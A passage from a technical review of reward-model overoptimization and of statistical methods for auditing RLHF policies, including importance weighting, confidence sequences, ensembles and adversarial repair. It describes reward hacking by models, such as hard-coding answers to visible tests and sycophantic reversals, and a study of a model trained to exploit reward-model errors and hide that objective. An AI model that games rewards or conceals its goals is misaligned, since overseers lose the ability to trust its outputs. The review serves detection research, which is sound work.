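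Optimizing a policy against the judge, or against a reward model with the same blind spots, makes this kind of error likely because it favours wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge treats two outputs alike if they share features such as length and are both correct or both wrong. Even under this assumption, an unchanged judge's error rates vary between policies, because different policies produce different mixes of outputs.

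Transport bias can also make a policy look worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert labels and automatic verdicts for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The analysis split the agents' *trajectories*, or sequences of actions, into three groups by length.

| Judge | Successes accepted, shortest third | Successes accepted, longest third |
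|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 48% |

If training taught an agent to take more steps, these judges would miss more of its successes. Applying error rates measured on the other agents to the one left out produced errors in the estimated success rate ranging from −19 to +10 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone is the cause.

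Their own evidence comes from partly simulated data with four agents. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, so that the only possible problem was transferring those rates between agents. The correction's largest bias was 24.5 percentage points, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts.

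Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of output did not fully fix this in another simulation. The team sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools, and relied on a kind's error rates only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's trajectories were of a kind that met this standard. With 4,800 labels, 80% were, but the estimated success rate was still off by 7.7 points on average.

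When some kinds of output are unlabelled and nothing else is known about them, an auditor can only report a range. In one of the team's examples, the labels covered 80% of an agent's trajectories, and the successes among those made up 44.5% of all trajectories. The other 20% could all have been failures or all successes, so the success rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true value was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short trajectories gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

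Adding more judges doesn't remove the need for labels either. If three judges made independent mistakes, all their error rates could be worked out from how often they agree, but the cited analysis found that the judges in AgentRewardBench tended to make the same mistakes. In simulations, as this dependence grew stronger, the label-free method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. When people checked a random 10% of outputs, the average error stayed below 1 point.

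### When the model chooses its own test cases

A further problem is that a reward model's own mistakes influence which outputs the policy produces. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. Their example is a protein engineer who measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and uses the model to propose a new protein that should be better than any of them. The relationship between a protein and its properties stays the same, but the distribution of proteins changes in a way that depends on the measurements used to train the model.

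In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs differ from the training inputs but are independent of them. A hospital might use a diagnostic model on older patients than the ones it learned from, but the model's mistakes had no effect on which patients came. Under feedback, the model's predictions guide which proteins are proposed, so its errors on those proteins can have a complicated and unknown relationship to its errors on the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) point out in *Is novelty predictable?* that the engineer can't avoid this by staying close to known proteins, because finding a new property means searching where the model is least trustworthy.

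*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates the effect with a tiny reward model and actions that are points on a plane. At first, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's actions accurately. As training changed the policy, the reward model's accuracy on such pairs fell quickly, and true reward rose and then declined.

Fannjiang and colleagues give a method for attaching honest error margins to predictions under feedback. It weights each labelled example by

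$$v(x)=\frac{\text{probability of }x\text{ under the new distribution}}{\text{probability of }x\text{ under the old one}},$$

so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. The resulting 90% confidence sets contain the true value at least 90% of the time, averaged over repetitions of the whole process.

The method can't supply information that the labels lack. At 5 nats, a typical output of the optimized policy is about $e^5$, or 148, times as likely as under the reference policy. If 1,000 labelled outputs have an average weight of 1 and the new output has a weight of 148, the new output carries 13% of the total weight. A 90% set can exclude a value only if the labelled outputs carry at least 90% of the weight, so here it has to include every possible value.

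### Auditing the policy in use

The more reliable approach is to draw outputs from the policy in question and check a random sample of them. Some outputs can be more likely to be checked than others, as long as the auditor knows each output's probability of being checked and divides the finding by that probability. Moya and colleagues' estimate uses this method, called *inverse-probability weighting*.

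Suppose a verifier accepts five outputs, two on hard problems and three on easy ones. The auditor checks each hard-problem output with probability 0.8 and each easy-problem one with probability 0.2. One output of each kind is incorrect, so the true error rate is 40%. If the auditor checks the incorrect hard-problem output, it counts as $1/0.8=1.25$ errors. The incorrect easy-problem output, if checked, counts as $1/0.2=5$ errors, because the auditor checks only one in five such outputs on average. The estimated error rate is the total divided by the five accepted outputs.

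| Wrong outputs the auditor happens to check | Chance | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 0% |
| Only the one on a hard problem | 64% | 25% |
| Only the one on an easy problem | 4% | 100% |
| Both | 16% | 125% |

These estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 40%. Any single estimate can be far off, and one of them is impossible as an error rate. Estimates vary less with more outputs, but small audit probabilities always make them noisier.

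Predictions can reduce the noise. Let $m_i$ be a model's estimate of the probability that output $i$ is wrong, $Y_i$ the truth (1 if wrong, 0 if not), $\varphi_i$ the chance of an audit, and $R_i$ equal to 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. *Augmented* inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) estimates the error rate as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-m_i)\Big].$$

The audit now only has to correct the predictions. If a model predicts 0.8 for both wrong outputs in the example and 0.1 for the three correct ones, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 41 percentage points to 10. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average as long as the prediction for an output doesn't use that output's own label. So a reward model with unknown blind spots can provide the predictions without biasing the estimate.

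In the simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this method's bias stayed under 0.3 points and that its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. With 48 kinds of trajectory, a random audit of 12% of the new agent's trajectories gave an average error of about 2 points. The team treats expert labels as the truth throughout, so any mistakes by human auditors would carry into the estimate.

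### Looking at the results early

Auditors often check their results as they go and stop once the answer looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check at a point chosen in advance, and each additional check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, computing a new interval after each output, up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

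A *confidence sequence* stays valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results. One way to build it is to imagine, for each candidate error rate, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate. The gambler bets part of the money that the findings will come out higher than the rate predicts, and the rest that they will come out lower. If the candidate rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor therefore discards a candidate rate once its gambler has $20. In the same simulation, the sequence contained the true error rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits.

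Looking at the results after every check makes the interval wider. In the clean audit above, 3,000 checks ruled out error rates over 0.1%. An auditor who looks at the results each time needs about 3,700 clean checks to rule out the same rates, if the gambler always places nearly the largest bet allowed.

The guarantee covers a frozen policy on independently drawn tasks. Tasks from the same software repository, for example, may not be independent. When Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with 10 tasks each, treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 19% of the time. Accounting for the grouping by repository cut this to 3.5%.

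Training violates the guarantee more seriously, since each update changes the error rate that the auditor is trying to estimate. A developer could try to reuse old labels by weighting each one by how many times more probable its output is under the new policy than under the old one. A standard rule of thumb estimates how many new labels the old ones are worth by dividing their number by the average squared weight, which is $1+\chi^2$ and is never less than $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. By this rule, 3,000 old labels are worth at most about 2,700 new ones after a change of 0.1 nats, and at most about 20 after 5 nats. If the old sample contained no accepted errors, the estimated error rate is zero under any weighting. Each substantial round of training therefore requires labels on the new policy's outputs.

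### Grading a policy with the model that trained it

Scoring the optimized policy with the reward model is much cheaper than collecting new labels, but the result will usually be too favourable. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined the same practice in management research. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to choose better decisions and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a fitted model, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

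Researchers defend this by saying that the model is accurate on held-out data, or that they evaluated with a second model trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that neither is enough. In a version of their example, a treatment's benefit rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line explains 96% of the variation in benefit, but a researcher who relied on it would choose a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the real benefit is 0.

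A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so it would repeat the error and appear to confirm the first. Fresh data can expose the usual form of the optimizer's curse, which comes from random noise, but here the error comes from the shape of the model, and every model of that shape shares it. A similar result has been proved for models that can represent the truth but are regularized, meaning trained to avoid complicated fits. A developer has the same problem when grading the policy with a second reward model trained by the same method on comparisons from the same source.

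Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to 43 locations to raise employment. They constructed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Evaluation with a model nevertheless showed gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real programs. The published gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of those studies produced new estimates without a model, which Bastani and colleagues accept as rigorous evidence of a gain.

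Inverse-probability weighting gives valid but very noisy estimates in the refugee problem, because a proposed location rarely matches the one where a past refugee went. Developers of language models are better placed because they can generate as many outputs from the new policy as they like and have people evaluate a random sample.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers also have to choose a reward model before optimizing, and they usually do so by comparing accuracy on a benchmark. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well that accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared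 the improvement from optimizing against the proxy with the improvement from optimizing against the gold model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still perform quite differently. These correlations may also overstate how well accuracy predicts the outcome, because the ten reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed. Even Shang and colleagues' improved accuracy measure sometimes correlates only weakly with a policy's performance after training.

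In the earlier model with normally distributed quality and independent normal errors, accuracy would be all a developer needed. If $k$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real quality, the probability of ranking a random pair correctly is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{k}.$$

Wen and colleagues solve an equivalent equation numerically. An accuracy of 75% means $k$ is one half, so half of any rise in score is real. Not all the measured results followed this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as N grew in best-of-N sampling, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to Goodhart effects other than the regressional one.

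Testing reward models on outputs from the policy that would later be optimized did not consistently improve the prediction. For best-of-N, the correlation was 0.64 with those outputs and 0.75 with the benchmark's original mixture. The quality of the test outputs mattered more. Comparisons between good and middling outputs were the most useful for predicting PPO results, probably because PPO pushes the policy toward the best outputs. For best-of-N, comparisons between middling and poor outputs worked better.

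Benchmark scores may be most useful for rejecting bad reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), low scores roughly predicted poor results from PPO, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. This held only when the reward model suited the policy. When the two started from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy, and results also fell significantly when the two were trained on different prompts. Developers therefore can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether a reward model will work with a particular policy.

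### From one exploit to others

When an audit finds that a policy exploits one error in its reward model, the policy may also exploit others. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at the AI company Anthropic to exploit many errors. The researchers made up 52 reward model errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents that described these errors as real findings. Next, they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and removed examples where the other five could apply.

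The model began to exploit the five held-out errors as well. These included supposed preferences for poems followed by extra rhymes about the task and for legal discussions that end by urging the user to call 911 about any crime. The model showed such behaviours in 17% of the responses where they were possible before the training, since some occur naturally, and in 45% afterwards. The rate for the 47 trained errors rose only from 23% to 37%. The model also picked up new errors from its prompt. After reading a news article about reward models favouring code blocks, it sometimes put needless code blocks into answers about something else.

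Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. A developer who noticed it adding chocolate to recipes and penalized only that would have left the tendency in place. Deng and colleagues' coding runs suggest a simpler way for exploits to spread, since hard-coding works on any problem with visible tests. But hard-coding is a single trick, whereas adding chocolate and urging people to call 911 are connected only by the model's belief that they score well.

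The testbed also shows how little people may learn from a model's outputs alone. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its training data, and each found the documents about reward models after a total of 1.5 to 31 hours of work. The fourth could only prompt the model. It spent more than 70 hours, identified under 15% of the behaviours and never found what connected them. It couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour separately.

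The training was highly artificial. The documents stated every error outright, and when Marks and colleagues trained a model without those documents, it showed the held-out behaviours much less. Real reward models penalize the behaviours that exploit the 47 errors, so the team used a language model that rewarded them instead. The team also trained the model to conceal its objective. An ordinary policy isn't given a list of errors, though its training data may include real research on what reward models overrate. It is unknown how readily a policy would generalize from that research.

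## What repairing the reward model achieves

A developer who finds an accepted error can label it, retrain the reward model, optimize the policy again and run another audit. The result depends on how broadly the reward model generalizes from the label. If an auditor marks down a program that hard-codes the answer 580986, the reward model may learn to penalize hard-coded answers in general. But it may learn to penalize only that number, and then the policy can keep hard-coding others. Training on varied examples of the error, each paired with a correct program that looks similar, should make the broader generalization more likely. With a pass/fail verifier, the developer can sometimes enforce the general rule directly, for instance by adding hidden tests that a program can't pass by memorizing the visible ones.

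### Where the probability goes after a repair

Repairing one error can make another more common. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, Proxy A overrated two bad ones, d and e. The table shows what the trained policy produces at $\beta=0.05$ as a developer corrects those scores one at a time.

| Scores corrected | Output c (the best) | Output d (bad) | Output e (bad) | Average true reward |
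|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 47% | 33% | 0.40 |
| e | 29% | 71% | under 0.1% | 0.55 |
| e and d | over 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.90 |

Correcting the reward model's score for e removes nearly all of e's probability. The other outputs gain in proportion to the probability they already had, so d, which had the most, gains the most. The repair still helps, because the average true reward rises and the combined probability of the two bad outputs falls from 80% to 71%. Best-of-4,096 similarly switches from e to d.

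Two repairs are enough here because the proxy overrates only two outputs. A language model can produce vastly more outputs, and its developer doesn't know how many of them the proxy still overrates.

### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Chasing the Tail*, the standard remedy for overoptimization is to keep collecting human labels as the policy changes, but this is slow and expensive. Two methods from 2026 retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs using the reward model's own scores instead of new human labels.

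SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model a second output, which estimates the average score the current policy will get on a prompt. Responses that score well above this estimate become good examples and those well below it become bad ones, and training pushes the two groups further apart. The table gives the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks, using outputs from a 4-billion-parameter policy.

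| Further training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4% |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5% |
| SAVE while the policy trains | 77.3% |
| Same, but with the average score of the sampled responses replacing the learned estimate | 68.6% |

The gain is small and depends on the policy used. With a different policy, SAVE reached only 76.7%, a loss of more than seven points, and accuracy on the benchmark for agreement with preferences fell by 0.9 points. However, a new policy trained with the improved reward model did better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate was 54.2% instead of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended instructions.

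In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model an extra input, the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. Their method, R2M, treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a labelled pair, then retrains only the scoring layer and the component that reads the hidden states. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another.

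The hidden states seem to matter more than the self-made labels. When Huang and colleagues retrained the scoring layer without the hidden states, policies improved a little on dialogue but got much worse on summarization, where the win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%, while the full method raised it to 81.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, but this barely changed their reward model's average accuracy. They point out that this pairing forces the two scores apart even when the responses are equally good.

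Neither method directly corrects a blind spot. Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 1.0, and a bad answer that deserves 0 scores 2.0. SAVE counts that answer as a good example and pushes its score higher. R2M also has a training term that widens the gaps between scores. Huang and colleagues argue that this won't amplify mistakes because random errors cancel out on average, but a blind spot is a systematic error, so it doesn't cancel. These methods may make a reward model more consistent on the outputs it now scores, which could explain the gains. However, a developer who has found an error that the reward model accepts still needs to supply the correct label.

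### Searching for errors before training finds them

A developer can also search for overrated outputs in advance. Adv-RM, an attack by Bukharin and colleagues, trains a policy to produce outputs that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. The developer then adds about 1,000 of these outputs to the training data, pairing each with an ordinary output that is labeled as preferred. No person labels the pairs, so the accuracy of the labels depends on the second reward model's scores.

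Policies trained against reward models repaired in this way kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. However, the best quality they reached in a test with a gold reward model was only slightly higher. Two rounds of attack and repair roughly tripled the computation required. After the second round, the attack no longer worked and further rounds brought minimal gains. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues think this happened because the examples were too alike.

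The errors that Adv-RM found were mostly unlike those that ordinary training produced. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy against the same reward model for three times as long as was best for quality, then counted outputs that scored above average on the proxy but about two standard deviations below average on the gold reward model. The over-trained policy produced such an output on 1% to 3% of prompts, while Adv-RM, which had four tries per prompt, did so on 93% to 100%. Many of the over-trained policy's outputs were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

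This difference makes sense because the attack searches for the largest disagreement between two reward models, however strange the text, while training favors outputs that raise the score and that the policy is already fairly likely to produce. Repairing the strange errors also delayed the ordinary ones, for less obvious reasons. Perhaps the reward model learned to give lower scores to unusual outputs in general.

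*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a search that takes less compute and builds a misleading answer one token at a time. To find an overrated bad answer, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, it takes that policy's most likely next tokens and favours the one that gives the partial answer the highest reward. To find an underrated good answer, it uses a well-trained policy and favours the token that gives the lowest reward.

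Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to 5% of the training pairs and retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model with the errors the search found. On two safety datasets, the repaired model was on average less affected by padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or three and about nine pairs out of 512. The search was clearly better than simpler methods at finding underrated good answers, but only about as good as them at finding overrated bad ones, which are the errors that optimization selects for. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test whether training would have exploited the same errors.

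Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and adds a detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. A "hacker" policy tries to earn high scores without being caught, and an "auditor", which is an automatic classifier and not a person, reads the reward model's internal activations and tries to catch it. A new policy then trains on the reward

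$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the original score, $A$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the penalty is. In a test with equally high-scoring outputs, $A$ averaged 0.82 for genuine outputs and 0.19 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, those values multiply the score by 0.67 and 0.04. (The formula needs positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would reward the exploit.)

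The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an old model by 2026. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 148 | 347 | 162 |
| Programs that game the tests | 4.2% | 61.3% | 19.6% |

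Helpfulness, summary quality and the share of problems solved were all slightly higher with the detector than with ordinary training. A detector trained on one kind of exploit worked only partly on others. The sycophancy detector had an AUC of 0.77 on padded summaries but only 0.58 on gamed tests, where guessing would score 0.5. Training with it lowered the gaming rate only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

Beigi and colleagues argue that their hacker finds the same exploits as later training because both start from the same model. The drop in hacking suggests some overlap, but it isn't a direct comparison of the two sets of exploits. The classifier's training labels also depend on an output's source rather than its quality. Responses that people preferred count as genuine, and everything the hacker writes counts as an exploit. The classifier may therefore be learning, in part, to recognize text unlike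 the human-preferred examples. That would suppress familiar exploits but could also penalize good answers in an unfamiliar style.

### Improving accuracy among the best outputs

Retraining can also concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs, where optimization ends up. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much this matters in a simple model in which true quality and proxy scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference policy. With $Q(u)$ again standing for the true quality of outputs at score rank $u$, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives an average quality of

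$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.3 nats. If the reward model orders every output correctly, average quality is 0.900. Reversing the order of the bottom half lowers it only to 0.898, but reversing the top half lowers it to 0.595. Neither reversal changes the KL divergence.

To improve how the reward model ranks the best outputs, a developer needs examples of excellent ones, which the policy rarely produces. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn to recognize those models' style instead of the answers' quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *rubrics*, lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

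A very good answer and an excellent one may meet all the same criteria in a rubric and tie. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, GPT-4.1 broke the tie by adding a criterion that only one answer met, which was to recommend urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

The table compares rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The high-reward pairs came from a stronger model than the low-reward pairs, and a tie counted as a mistake. The win rates are against a stronger version of the policy on health questions.

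| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Comparing one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Comparing one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Comparing four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Same, from a more varied set of models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

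Comparing great answers improved accuracy mostly on high-reward pairs, and policies trained on the resulting scores won more often. The last row is a partial exception, since the win rate rose although high-reward accuracy fell slightly. Even the best rubrics disagreed with GPT-4.1 or produced a tie on about half of the high-reward pairs. In longer training runs, the policy's quality still declined eventually, but much later than with the simpler rubrics.

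GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so the win rates can't reveal errors in its judgment. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of better rubrics from differences in taste between the rubric writer and the judge. They also tested the health policies on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, and the score rose from 0.300 with the simplest rubrics to 0.351 with the best.

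### Ensembles and the errors they share

An *ensemble* scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, so that one model's mistake counts for less. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make some of the same errors.

Suppose each of $m$ reward models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of their average score is

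$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

However many reward models an ensemble averages, the variance of its error never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between different models' errors. If true quality and each model's errors both have a variance of 1, half of the variance in a single model's scores reflects true quality. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 62%, and adding more models can't raise the share above 67%.

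Some ensembles also subtract a penalty when their members disagree. This helps with an error that only one member makes, but it can favour an error they all make. Suppose three reward models score a bad answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and a good answer 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0. Both answers average 3.0, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1.0. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves the bad answer with 2.9 and the good one with 2.0.

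Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts poor quality. On ordinary outputs, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score, so penalizing it would mostly have added noise. On outputs from their attack, where the models disagreed much more, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore more useful for flagging extreme outputs than for routinely correcting the reward.

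Ensembles still help only partly. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, averaging several reward models lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 52.8% and test gaming from 61.3% to 44.3%. Their detector reduced both by much more.

The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found on one large reward model rarely worked on another. This is weak evidence that reward models share few errors, because the method looked specifically for outputs that a second reward model scored low. When the target was the 340-billion-parameter model, for example, the second was the 70-billion-parameter one, so the search selected against any error the two had in common. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad output if all the reward models involved rate it highly.

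### Errors that auditors miss too

A human audit fails in the same way if the auditors share the reward model's blind spots, which is quite likely because a reward model learns from human choices. If annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will learn that preference, and an auditor who shares it will approve the wrong answer.

In the example with five outputs, suppose auditors can tell that e is bad but think d deserves 0.92, the score Proxy A gives it. In their first audit they find e, and the developer corrects its score. The retrained policy then produces d 71% of the time, and the auditors find nothing wrong in the next audit. They would estimate the policy's average quality at 0.91, but it is 0.55. More audits by the same people wouldn't help, because they would keep giving d the same score as the reward model.

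*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human evaluators approved more wrong answers after a model had gone through RLHF. This can happen even if the policy has no aim to deceive. As with the automatic judges described earlier, optimization can lead the policy to produce more of the wrong answers that evaluators tend to accept, which raises their error rate even if they are as careful as before. The finding is from 2024 models, so the size of the effect may be different now.

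Automatic auditors can share errors too. Bukharin and colleagues had people and language models judge whether their attacks had really produced worse answers.

| Reward model under attack | Human evaluators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B roughly agreed with people except when the reward model under attack was also from the Llama family. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but one such case is weak evidence. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron often hid nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and Llama 405B may instead just be bad at noticing that. Either way, a developer who used Llama 405B to audit that reward model would have missed most of the errors that people saw.

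An audit adds information only where its errors differ from the reward model's. A similar model, or more annotators like the original ones, may add little even if they are accurate on average. A check that works differently is more useful, such as running a program on new inputs or giving a specialist enough time to verify each claim.

A developer can test whether reviewers share the reward model's errors by adding outputs already known to be bad to an audit, half with high proxy scores and half with low ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the low-scoring ones but only 50% of the high-scoring ones. Their mistakes overlap with the reward model's, and an audit that finds errors in 5% of high-scoring outputs has probably missed errors in about another 5%. This test can't measure errors that nobody has recognized yet, because the developer needs some other way to know that the planted outputs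 are bad.
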